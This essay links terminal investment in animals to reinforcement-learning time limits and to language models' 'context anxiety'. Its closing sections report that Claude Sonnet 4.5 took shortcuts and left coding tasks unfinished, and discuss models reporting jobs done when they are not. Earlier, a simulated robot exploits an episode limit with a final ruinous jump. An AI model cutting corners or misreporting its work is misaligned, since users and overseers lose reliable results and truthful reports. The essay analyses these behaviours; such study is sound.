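The evidence from male chamois is also mixed. In *Contrasting Life Histories in Neighbouring Populations of a Large Mammal*, Mason, Chirichella and colleagues (2011) used 38 years of records of males shot by hunters to estimate how much weight males lose during the mating season, which they treated as a measure of effort. If males hold back in old age, the loss should be greatest in their prime, and if they invest terminally, it should keep growing with age. The neighbouring populations differed, which suggests that local conditions matter as well as the species. Because each male was weighed only once, the method assumes that males shot early and late in the season were otherwise alike.

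### The last breeding attempt

Wandering albatrosses can live for about 50 years and lay one egg at a time. Researchers have ringed chicks on Bird Island, off South Georgia, since 1972, so they know most of the birds' ages. The birds' breeding success falls after about age 14. Froy, Phillips and colleagues used 30 years of these records in *Age-related variation in reproductive traits in the wandering albatross* (2013) and found a striking rise at the final breeding attempt, both in success and in one of their main measures of parental investment. Froy describes terminal investment as rarely documented in vertebrates in the British Antarctic Survey's press release, *Saving the best for last* (2013).

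This is some of the best field evidence for terminal investment in an old animal, but we only know in hindsight which attempt was a parent's last. The bird may have worked harder because it was dying, or the extra work may have killed it. Froy and colleagues acknowledge that life history theory predicts both, and that either would produce a rise at the end.

The albatross's breeding schedule could also produce a rise in success at the final attempt. A pair that raises a chick is busy for most of a year and usually skips the next season, while a pair that fails early can try again the following year. A successful bird therefore has two years in which it could die before its next attempt. If half of all attempts succeed and a bird has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the chance that an attempt is its last is 19% after a success and 10% after a failure. About 66% of final attempts would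 then be successes, compared with 47% of the others, without any bird changing its effort. An analysis has to allow for this before attributing the whole rise to terminal investment. The rise in parental investment is somewhat harder to explain this way, though successful parents probably gave more care anyway.

It is also unclear why success falls before the final attempt. The press release suggests that older birds are less able to find food. But a 2015 study at South Georgia found no evidence that foraging declines with age, according to *Do Wandering Albatrosses get old?*, a news item from the secretariat of ACAP, an international treaty on albatrosses and petrels. If old albatrosses find food as well as ever, they may have been holding back until the final attempt.

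Torres and colleagues found no such late improvement in blue-footed boobies on Isla Isabel, where Velando and colleagues had injected old males. Torres's team followed 1,601 fledglings of 358 parents for 21 years and recorded which ones came back to breed within six years. Fledglings of parents aged about 6 to 12 were the most likely to return. Among parents under ten, young from the last brood were less likely to return than young from earlier broods. By the study's printed coefficients, the odds were about 60% lower for a four-year-old parent, and the gap closed at around age eight. When the parents were old, last broods did not do clearly better or worse than earlier ones.

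Young boobies that die early are probably often in poor health already, which would explain their weak last broods. Booby parents also keep feeding their young for 30 to 40 days after the young can fly, so a parent that falls ill at that stage could lose its brood. On this evidence, old boobies don't make a final effort merely because they are near death. The old males that Velando and colleagues studied had also been given an injection that acted as a sign of illness.

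Duffield and colleagues describe a study of song sparrows by Tarwater and Arcese (2017), who used 37 years of records to separate a female's age from the number of years she had left. Females put the most effort into breeding in their final year, but only if they were one or two years old. Song sparrows can live beyond five years, and reproductive effort declined among old females.

A two-year-old sparrow in her final year should invest terminally if she has some cue that her life will be short. She doesn't know her time to death, as the researchers do. If she had no cue, the effort may have come first and killed her. Old sparrows in their last year made no extra effort, although the simple rule predicts the most effort from them.

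### When wear makes caution pay

The usual explanation for such cases is constraint, meaning that old animals would breed harder if their bodies allowed it. McNamara and colleagues showed in 2009 that selection could favour the decline in breeding itself. Their condition-based model combines, at each moment, the young an animal produces, its risk of death and the change in its condition into a single quantity. An animal that maximises this quantity at every moment also does best over its whole life.

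A much simpler model shows how this can make a worn animal cautious. In it, an animal is either sound or worn. An animal that puts effort e into breeding has 2√e young in a season, as before. It also has an 80% chance of surviving dangers unrelated to breeding. The effort e is also the chance that breeding does it lasting damage, which turns a sound animal into a worn one and kills a worn one. Damage is never repaired, and there is no maximum age.

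For the worn animal, the total it can expect from here on is

W = 2√e + 0.8(1 − e)W

This is the healthy animal of the first worked example, whose later offspring now follow from the model itself. Its best effort is 0.25, and it can expect 2.5 offspring in all. For the sound animal, damage is not fatal, because it still leaves the 2.5 offspring that a worn animal can expect:

W = 2√e + 0.8[(1 − e)W + 2.5e]

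Its best effort is about 0.65, and W is about 4.05.

| Condition | Offspring it can expect | Offspring it would lose through damage | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.05 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| Worn | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |

The worn animal has less future left than the sound one, but it should take less risk. Its next injury would take all of that future, whereas the sound animal would lose only about two-fifths of its own. An animal that wears out as it ages should therefore do less and less, even though it could do more.

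The result assumes that later damage is worse than earlier damage. If a worn animal could take further injuries without getting any worse, it would have no reason to hold back. The result also assumes that no season is certain to be the last. If this one were, both animals should invest everything in it. McNamara and colleagues predict less investment with age "under broad conditions", so species in which damage works differently may be exceptions.

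Foo and colleagues take the model by McNamara and colleagues to imply that most threatened animals should breed less. In the simple model, the effect depends on the kind of threat. A wound that turns a sound animal into a worn one lowers its best effort from 0.65 to 0.25. A lasting danger that cuts survival from 80% to 40%, whatever the animal does, raises the best effort to 1 for sound and worn animals alike. An injection of dead germs could have either effect, depending on whether the animal responds to signs of infection as it would to a wound or to a danger it can't avoid.

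This may help explain the result in old boobies. A worn animal that raises its effort from 0.25 to 1 doubles the number of young it produces, which is close to the 98% rise that Velando and colleagues saw. The match is partly luck, because the numbers were chosen for convenience. The same danger would also raise an unworn animal's output by about a quarter, so this version can't explain why mature males did worse after the injection. Explaining that requires a model in which the animal can fight the infection, such as the threshold model that Duffield and colleagues tested on crickets.

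Some old animals don't hold back. Queens of the small ant *Cardiocondyla obscurior* lay eggs faster as they age, even months after mating, as Duffield and colleagues report. When Giehr, Grasse and colleagues (2017) infected queens with a deadly fungus, the queens laid faster still. Worker ants gather the queen's food and so bear much of the strain of breeding. She could therefore have less reason to hold back than a chamois or a sparrow, though the live fungus may also have affected the infected queens directly.

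### Mothers whose energy runs short

Barreaux and colleagues' model of the tsetse fly also produces a late decline, but in a different way. A tsetse mother gives birth to one larva at a time, sometimes as large as she is. After birth, the larva lives only on what she gave it until it emerges as an adult. Every nine days, the mother in the model chooses how much of her reserves to hand over. She has four chances to feed in that time, each with a 90% chance of success. She dies if her reserves run out, and she has a 1-in-11 chance of dying from something else. A larva that receives too little dies, and one that receives more becomes a better breeder.

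Barreaux and colleagues worked backwards from the last possible cycle to find the best decision for every age and level of reserves. They then simulated 1,000 mothers who followed these decisions. They repeated this with energy costs, feeding success, the energy from each meal or the risk of death changing with age, one or two at a time, and looked for cases in which the mothers' investment rose and then fell.

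A rising risk of death alone never produced this pattern, in any of five versions. Rising energy costs alone produced it in 7 of 18. When costs rose and the energy from each meal also rose before levelling off, it appeared in 297 of 432. These shares depend on the values that Barreaux and colleagues tried, so they aren't probabilities. But a changing energy budget can produce the pattern without harmful mutations or weaker selection in old age.

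In this model, the amount of energy a mother gives declines, but her effort, measured as a share of her reserves, may not. A mother whose reserves have fallen from 40 units to 20, and who gives 10 instead of 20, is still giving half. An observer who weighed only the larvae would think she was holding back. In McNamara and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, the worn animal could do more but does better by holding back. That explanation fits the heavy old chamois that skip breeding in poor years better than a shortage of energy does.

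Researchers can test that explanation by wearing animals out on purpose and measuring how hard they breed afterwards. *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort* (Boonekamp, Bauch and Verhulst, 2020) reports such a test in a wild bird population. Parents that had raised enlarged broods aged faster, meaning their death rate rose more steeply with age, and they later put more effort into breeding. Both results fit terminal investment. If each further bit of wear had harmed these parents more than the last, they should have eased off.

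The researchers chose which parents got extra chicks, so the result is hard to explain by good breeders outliving poor ones. It still comes from one population, and damage may work differently in a chamois. A more direct test would add chicks to the nests of old and young parents and compare the share of remaining life that each group loses per extra chick. If restraint in old age is a strategy, old parents should lose a larger share.

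## Reinforcement-learning agents that can see the time left

In the model of the worn animal, the expected number of offspring appeared on both sides of the equation, because a worn animal that survives the season faces the same prospects again. Computer scientists use similar equations in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives a description of its situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a number (the reward). Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, that the agent isn't told which action would have been best. Over many runs, or episodes, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more total reward. The agent can see the time left if the state includes a clock, meaning the number of steps remaining, but many agents have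 no clock.

### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it always acts as well as possible. An agent that knew V for every state would only have to look one step ahead:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. If chance affects what follows, V(s′) is an average over the possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value now is the largest sum of present reward and discounted later value that any available action can give. This is the Bellman equation. Almost all reinforcement-learning methods estimate values like V, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

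The animal formula W = b(e) + s(e)V has the same form, with offspring as the reward and the chance of survival in place of the discount factor. For the worn animal at its best effort, the formula gives 2.5 = 1 + 0.6 × 2.5.

However, an animal's survival depends on its effort, while γ stays the same whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a discount factor may be an inaccurate model of a random end when the end depends on the state or the action. A designer can get round this by making death a state that is worth nothing and has no way out. The animal's own risk of dying then enters through the average over next states, and γ can represent dangers that it has no influence over:

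W = b(e) + γs(e)V

With the first healthy animal's numbers, the best effort is 1/(4γ²), capped at 1. That is 0.25 with no discounting, about 0.31 with γ = 0.9, and 1 with γ = 0.5. The illness that halved survival at every level of effort had the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5.

If no action can end the episode, holding back does not help the agent survive. A lower discount factor γ then only makes it favour rewards that come sooner.

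### Discounting as a chance of survival

A reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9. An agent that does not discount, but has a 10% chance of dying at each step, has a 73% chance of living to collect it, so its expected reward is also about 7.3. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that this equivalence holds for every policy. An endless task with discounting is therefore equivalent to an undiscounted task that ends at a random time. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025), the undiscounted task is certain to end eventually.

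If an agent's discount factor γ is read as its chance of continuing after each step, the agent lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is 100 steps for the common choice of γ = 0.99. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this reading to an engineering process with hourly time steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. A discount factor of 0.99 would describe a process that fails after about four days on average.

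So a typical discount factor does not describe a real danger to the agent. Kaelbling and colleagues list three ways to interpret it: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. Only the survival interpretation connects it to the animals.

### How long to wait

Life history, economics and machine learning each already had a version of the same rule for when to collect a growing reward. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive all of them from one condition. An agent should wait while the reward's proportional growth rate is higher than the discount rate, and collect the reward when the two rates are equal. The discount rate is the proportion of value lost per unit of time, which for a reinforcement-learning agent is −ln γ per step.

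For a reward that grows linearly, such as food that accumulates at a steady rate, the proportional growth rate after τ steps is 1/τ. If the discount rate is h, the best time to collect is when

1/τ = h, or τ = 1/h

The best wait is 20 steps at a hazard of 0.05 per step and 10 steps at a hazard of 0.10. Waiting is risky even when it is the best choice, because only about 37% of agents facing the lower hazard survive for 20 steps.

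Tannira and Bettencourt also work through choices between collecting a reward now and collecting it later, at a hazard of 0.05. An agent at step 5 should wait for step 25, because the reward will be five times as large and the chance of surviving until then is about 37%. It should not wait for step 60, when the reward will be 12 times as large but the chance of surviving is only about 6%. If the reward instead grew at a constant percentage rate, the agent should either collect it at once or wait forever, depending on whether the hazard or the growth rate was higher.

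In life history theory, the discount rate is mortality plus the population's growth rate, which makes later offspring count for less. An organism should delay maturity as long as its fecundity grows faster with age than this rate. Higher mortality therefore favours breeding earlier.

Real animals are much less patient than they should be under this rule, given their mortality. Tannira and Bettencourt cite earlier studies in which the discount rates predicted from mortality alone are ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and other animals. Pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take a small reward now over a larger one later, even when waiting would get them more food overall. In the linear example, an animal with a mortality of 0.005 per step should wait 200 steps, but it would wait only 20 if it behaved as though the rate were ten times higher.

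Tannira and Bettencourt suggest, but do not test, that the gap comes from other influences, such as opportunities missed while waiting, uncertainty about the reward, and the risk of falling below what the animal needs to live. They also show that an observer cannot distinguish faster discounting from slower growth of the reward from choices alone. An animal that rushes may have sensed that its life will be short, or may expect nothing better to come along.

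### A constant chance of ending and a known end

A constant chance of ending makes an agent favor earlier rewards equally strongly at every step. After 1,000 steps, its chance of surviving the next one is the same as it was at the start, so in the same state it should do the same thing. When the end time is known, the best action can depend on how much time is left, even if nothing else has changed. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend the finite-horizon model when the agent's lifetime is known, and note that the agent's policy may change as its remaining lifetime shrinks.

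They illustrate the choice of model with three routes. Route A takes 2 steps to reach and then gives a reward of 2 per step. Route B takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 10, and route C takes 6 steps and gives a reward of 11. The table extends their example to longer horizons.

| Situation | Total from A | Total from B | Total from C | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps left | 6 | 0 | 0 | A |
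| 10 steps left | 16 | 50 | 44 | B |
| 20 steps left | 36 | 150 | 154 | C |
| 10% chance of ending at each step | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | B |

An agent that can see the time left should change its choice as time runs down, while an agent facing the constant 10% risk should choose B whenever it meets the three routes.

The same contrast appears in living things. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an organism with constant mortality whose fecundity is proportional to the energy it spends on breeding. It should put all its energy into growth until it reaches a certain size, then all of it into offspring. An annual plant also switches from growth to offspring, but because its life has a known end, it switches on a certain date, whatever its starting size.

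A known end also removes the need for discounting, because a finite number of rewards cannot add up to infinity. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that leaving out the discount factor avoids a systematic bias towards short-term rewards.

An agent may also face a constant hazard without knowing how large it is. Surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. If the hazard averages 0.05 but varies moderately between environments, Tannira and Bettencourt's formula can give a best wait of 40 steps for the linearly growing reward, instead of 20. This agent becomes more patient the longer it lasts, while an agent that sees its time running out tends to become less patient.

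### What agents with a clock did at the end

For many years, researchers ended training episodes after a fixed number of steps without telling the agent how many were left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) showed how this affected learning. Mathematicians had long known that the best policy for a limited time depends on the time left, but the designers of popular test tasks had largely overlooked this.

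Their simplest test is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe place, where staying earns nothing. It can jump at any time for a reward of 1, but it then lands in a trap where it loses 1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at the first step scores −8, jumping at the ninth scores 0 and jumping at the tenth scores 1. An agent that can see the time left can learn to stay for nine steps and then jump. For an agent that can't, every step in the safe place looks the same, so its best option is never to jump.

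If this problem has a constant chance of ending at each step instead of a known end, there is no last moment to wait for. An agent should jump at once if that chance is more than one half, because it would then expect to spend less than one step in the trap. Otherwise it should never jump.

In a second problem, the agent drives a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from an exit. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of moving forward one place. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Of the paper's problems, this is the closest to the animal's choice, because the action more likely to bring the reward nearer can also end the episode.

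When the car is one place from the exit and one step remains, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying in the queue 50%. A crash at that point is no worse than running out of time. With two steps left, it is slightly better to stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails (90% against 88% for overtaking first). When the car is two places from the exit, the agent should overtake if three or fewer steps remain and stay in the queue if four remain. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock learned to adjust its risk to the time and distance left in this way. Agents without a clock learned fixed habits that varied with the random starting point of training.

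They also trained agents on 19 standard tasks with simulated robots, with and without a clock among the inputs. The clock improved results on several tasks and made training more stable. The agents without a clock often did equally well at first and then stopped improving. As they got better, they reached the time limit more often, so the same posture was sometimes followed by a lot of reward and sometimes by none. Without discounting, this inconsistency was worse, and training without a clock often collapsed.

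In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock learned that the reward still to come shrinks as the end approaches, while the agent without one learned a single average estimate for the whole episode. The shrinking estimate is the counterpart of residual reproductive value, and only an agent with that estimate can respond to its decline.

A simulated one-legged hopping robot earned reward for moving forward. With a clock and a limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining some extra distance but falling. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". If the simulation had continued, the fall would have ended the run. By contrast, some agents without a clock or discounting stayed in place to collect a small bonus for not falling.

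The jump is a clear example of terminal investment in the loose sense, since the robot takes a ruinous action only when the episode is about to end. But it depends on how training treats the time limit. Often the limit is only a convenience, and the designer wants a robot that can keep hopping. Pardo and colleagues therefore tried a second method, partial-episode bootstrapping, which treats the limit as an interruption instead of an end. When a time limit cuts off an episode, the method adds the estimated value of the last state to the reward. Robots trained this way in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A final jump would have lowered their score, because training also counted the reward they could expect after the limit.

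### Newer agents need more than a clock

Jia and Chen (2025), in *Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm with two extra inputs, the time left and a setting for how fast its internal clock runs. On the shortest feasible schedule, the arm put a cube in a box in 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for an ordinary policy. It slid the cube while grasping it and released it in a throw-like motion.

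Given twice the minimum time, the policy that could see the time left moved more gently and succeeded much more often on task versions it had not seen in training. It stacked cubes in 9 of 10 trials, while the ordinary policy did so in 1 of 10. It also poured 40 grains without spilling in 8 of 10 trials, while the ordinary policy spilled in all 10. When experimenters pushed the object during a delivery with a fixed deadline, the robot arm regained its grip and then sped up. It succeeded in 7 of 10 of these trials.

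The arm learned its fast moves before it learned to use the clock, though. Jia and Chen first trained a policy purely for speed and copied its behaviour into the arm's policy. They then trained the arm to use the clock, which taught it when to make those moves.

In simulation, an agent that received the time inputs, but whose reward did not depend on keeping to a schedule, behaved much the same however much time it had. Adding a penalty for finishing early or late helped, but the agent still idled and then rushed. It used the extra time to work carefully only when Jia and Chen also limited how violently objects could move, with a stricter limit when there was more time. An agent can therefore rush near a deadline just because its training gave it no reason to start earlier.

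In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found much the same with language models, which are programs that produce text and can operate other software. They used two versions of Qwen3.5, with about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The agents completed tasks across several simulated apps, with a limit on steps, app calls or tokens. Every turn, they received a message showing their total budget and how much was left.

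Before any further training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps and the smaller one 19%. Agents trained only for success did better, but they still often exceeded their budgets, although they received the same messages. Agents that were also penalised for exceeding the budget did considerably better at both completing tasks and staying within budget, including with budgets they had not met before. Three of these agents made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only for success made about one call per step at every budget.

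Lamb and colleagues do not discount future rewards, so only the budget and the penalties push their agents to finish. The agents' own actions use up the budget, as an animal's effort uses up its chance of survival. But running over the budget need not end the episode, and letting agents do so in training helped. Averaged over the experiments, agents that could exceed the budget but got no reward if they did came within 3.3 percentage points of the best method at each budget. Agents whose training episodes ended at the limit were 7.6 points behind. An agent stopped at the limit never learns what its later actions would have led to.

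Other designers build the limit into the state or the reward. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), a search agent's state includes the number of searches it has left. *Engagement Process* (2026) trains a reasoning model with budgets of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and notes that high accuracy without a limit does not mean that a model takes account of its budget. *Roboclock* (2026) tests robots on 60 tasks with deadlines, time windows and production targets, and measures success with and without the delay from the robot's own computing. A robot that takes longer to choose an action has less time to carry it out.

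The reward can push an agent towards haste or delay, depending on its design. In *Timely Machine* (2026), a late answer earns nothing, while a correct answer given on time earns a bonus that increases with the share of the allowed time used. Finishing in half the allowed time earns only about 71% of the full bonus, so the agent has a reason to keep working until close to the deadline.

Lamb and colleagues gave a score of −1 to every run that went over budget, even a successful one. Agents scored this way generally kept to their budgets better than under any other scheme, but they were 6.0 percentage points behind the best method in tasks completed within budget. Agents that earned nothing for overspending were 3.3 points behind. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make an agent hesitate near the limit and give up some tasks it could have finished in time.

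## Language models that believe their room or time is running out

Lamb and colleagues' agents could see how much of their budget was left, but many language models have to estimate theirs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. During a long job, such as building software over several hours, the instructions, the files the model opens and everything it writes gradually fill the window. Once the window is full, the software running the model must end the run or clear space.

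Engineers informally call it "context anxiety" when a model cuts work short because it believes, often wrongly, that it will run out of tokens. "Believes" here means that the model writes or acts as though little room remains. Neither "anxiety" nor "believes" implies that the model feels anything.

A model that expects to run out of room or time may work faster, finishing the same job with fewer tokens or steps. It may cut corners, skipping part of the job or breaking a rule to get a result that looks complete, or it may give up. Giving up is sometimes right because some jobs don't fit in the room left, so good evidence of context anxiety has to show that the model had enough room.

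### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near its limit

The name caught on after Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, rebuilt the agent around Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first its engineers had seen that took account of its own context window. As the model neared the limit, it began summarising its progress unprompted and settled on fixes more quickly to close tasks. It also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it still had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low.

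The model's other habits also changed as the window filled. Early on, it ran many commands at the same time, which used up the window faster, and near the end it became more cautious. It also wrote more notes to itself, sometimes using more tokens on them than on the problem. The notes left out important details, and Devin did worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system. Preparing for the end of the window can therefore waste the room a model has left.

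Cognition's engineers told the model firmly not to wrap up early. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so they repeated them at the end. They also had success using a version of the model with a million-token context window but stopping each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

This trick is the most informative part of the account because it changed the limit the model seemed to go by without giving it more room. The shortcuts stopped when the apparent limit moved, which suggests that they were a response to a cue, as the old boobies' breeding was to a false infection. But Cognition doesn't report how often the model took shortcuts before and after, and the million-token version was a test release that may have differed in other ways.

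Anthropic saw the same behavior in its own coding experiments. Its engineers first tried compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so they cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a written handover from the old one. That worked, but it used more tokens, took longer and depended on the handover containing everything the next agent needed.

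### A puzzle whose length is known

Coding jobs are a poor test of context anxiety, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a good solution needs. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 12 need 4,095.

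Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and analysed 1,585 attempts. Another language model read the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer and looked for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. They then divided the failures into those where the model wrote that it lacked room and gave up, and those where it tried and got the moves wrong.

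The judge was only moderately reliable. On 50 sample attempts, it wrongly found context anxiety in 21% of the cases where human readers saw none and missed it in 20% of the cases where they saw it. The human readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with a panel of judge models, scoring 0.48 versus 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table shows the share of each model's failures that Igbinedion and colleagues attribute to context anxiety. It also compares each model's token limit for one response with the number of tokens needed for the 12-disk answer, calculated from their estimates of 13 tokens per move for most models and 25 for Claude.

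| Model | Output limit | Needed for 12 disks | Failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64,000 | about 102,000 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60,000 | about 53,000 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | about 53,000 | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | about 53,000 | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64,000 | about 102,000 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | about 53,000 | 5.1% |

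By Igbinedion and colleagues' own estimates, the 12-disk answer was too long for either Claude model, although they state that every problem fitted within the models' limits. The Claude models were right to refuse to write it out. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could fit the answer only if they first reasoned for fewer than 7,000 tokens, so their doubts were also reasonable. The paper reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk problems. That should have been impossible if the estimates are right, and 2% isn't a possible score on 30 problems, because one success would be 3%.

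This weakens the result for Sonnet 3.7 but doesn't overturn it. Going by its accuracy at each size, about 35% of its failures were on the 12-disk problems. Even if it gave up on all of those, about 59% of its remaining failures would still count as context anxiety.

Cognition and Anthropic had trouble with Sonnet 4.5 changing its behaviour as its context window filled during long coding sessions, yet only about a tenth of its failures on the puzzle involved giving up for lack of room. The studies may be measuring different things, since the puzzle tests whether a model thinks a single answer is too long to write.

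Igbinedion and colleagues also compared attempts by the same model on problems of the same size. Attempts with signs of context anxiety were 15 percentage points less likely to be correct. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model that declines to write out the moves always fails. Among correct answers, those with signs of context anxiety were 54% longer, by about 2,300 tokens. They take this as a sign that worry makes models less efficient, but a model that reasons for longer also has more chances to remark on the length of its answer.

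A second task, finding the shortest path across a grid with obstacles, gave the opposite result on length. Correct answers with signs of context anxiety were shorter than other correct answers. Igbinedion and colleagues say the two tasks agree, which is true for accuracy but not for length. They estimate that the largest grid needed about 7,000 tokens of output, assuming the model redraws the grid after each move. But the instructions asked only for a list of directions, about 24 short lines, so any worry about space was almost certainly misplaced.

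### Did the models misjudge the length?

Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. To test this, they showed each model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained. Models that had shown signs of context anxiety guessed 24% too high on average, while the others guessed 19% too low.

The timing of the question is a serious problem. A model decides whether to write out 4,095 moves before it writes them, so the relevant estimate is the one it would make then. A model that gave up may have written only a few lines, and misjudging their length reveals little about how long it expected the full solution to be. The question also left out the reasoning, which counts toward the same limit.

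An error of 24% is also too small to explain most of the giving up. A model that uses 13 tokens per move needs about 13,300 tokens for the 10-disk answer. If it overestimated by 24%, it would expect to need about 16,500, still far below a limit of 60,000. The error could change the decision only on the 12-disk problems, where it would turn 53,000 tokens into 66,000. If models give up on smaller puzzles because they think the answer won't fit, they must be overestimating its length by much more before they start, or assuming a much lower limit. The prompt didn't state a limit, and the study didn't ask the models what they thought it was. A better test would ask each model to estimate the answer's length and the limit before it started.

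### Training the habit away

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model not among the six. They collected correct solutions from several models, threw out those whose reasoning showed signs of context anxiety, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning in the rest. They trained it only on even numbers of disks and tested it on 3, 5 and 7.

| Disks | Signs of context anxiety, before | After | Solved out of 30, before | After |
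|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 23 | 25 |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 1 | 2 |

The training cut the signs of context anxiety by more than half on the two smaller puzzles and by a little less than half on the largest, but the model solved only three more problems out of 90. A 7-disk answer takes only about 1,700 tokens, so the original model's complaints about length were clearly unfounded. But when it stopped complaining, it mostly failed in another way, sometimes after reasoning for up to 38,000 tokens. This model, at least, was mostly not giving up on puzzles it could solve.

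The training looks somewhat better next to a comparison run, in which Igbinedion and colleagues trained another copy on all the correct solutions, including those with signs of context anxiety. That copy solved only 14 of the 5-disk problems, down from 23. On the smallest grids in the path-finding task, which neither copy had trained on, the copy trained on filtered examples went from 1 correct out of 30 to 9, and the copy trained on all the examples reached 7. The filtering helped with the puzzle, but most of the improvement on the grids came from imitating correct reasoning of any kind.

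### Why a model might learn to stop early

Training by trial and error could teach a model to wrap up early if a run ends when the context window fills up. Suppose a model has finished part of a job and would score 0.6 by wrapping up now. Carrying on would score 1 if the rest of the job fits in the window and 0 if it doesn't. At a 50% chance of fitting, carrying on averages 0.5, so wrapping up is better. If the same model is later used with compaction, which lets it continue after the window fills, carrying on might succeed 90% of the time. A model that still wraps up would then score 0.3 less on average.

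To prevent the hopping robot's final jump, Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as an interruption. The equivalent for a language model would be to let training runs continue through compaction, so that the work done afterwards also counts.

Developers may also reward a model for using less time or fewer tokens, which could produce a similar habit. If the jobs in training are shorter than the jobs people later give it, the model will tend to stop too soon. Models with this habit should stop after a certain amount of work, whatever the size of the window, while models trained on runs that end when the window fills should stop near the apparent limit. Cognition's trick favours the window explanation for Sonnet 4.5, since changing only the size of the window removed the shortcuts.

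A model can also stop early because it is unreliable. A long job has many points at which the model could wrongly decide that it has finished. One such mistake ends the job, while wrongly carrying on only uses a few extra tokens. With 50 such points and a 2% chance of a mistake at each, the model stops early 64% of the time. Unreliability alone would not make these mistakes cluster near the limit.

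Stopping before compaction may even be sensible, because a summary can lose details the model needs. In that case, the model's mistake is reporting the job as done when it isn't. Nobody has published a direct test of these explanations. Such a test would involve training two copies of a model in the same way, except that a full context window would end the run for only one of them.

If training is the cause, newer models with different training should behave differently, and some do. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so its engineers could drop the fresh starts and rely on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone. Neither account includes measurements, and users' experiences vary. Some people saw Opus 4.5 stop large jobs just before its window filled, and saw this less often in Opus 4.6 with a million-token window.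 Opus 4.6 still sometimes stopped well short of its limit, while other users complained that it did work they hadn't asked for. None of these accounts covers models later than Opus 4.6, which was released in early 2026.

### Changing only what a model knows about the time

Testing how a deadline affects a model requires keeping the job and the real deadline the same and changing only what the model knows about the time. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) did this with negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on matters such as salary, bonus and holidays. Each had private scores for the possible terms. At each turn, a model could accept the latest offer, make a new one or walk away.

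The negotiations had a limit of four, five or six minutes, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. One group of models received the limit only at the start. The other group also received the number of seconds left at every turn.

With the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Models with a countdown were much more likely to accept an offer of the same value. They used about as many words per negotiation (634, against 627 without the countdown), and their offers were no worse. The countdown therefore improved the result without any sign that the models cut corners.

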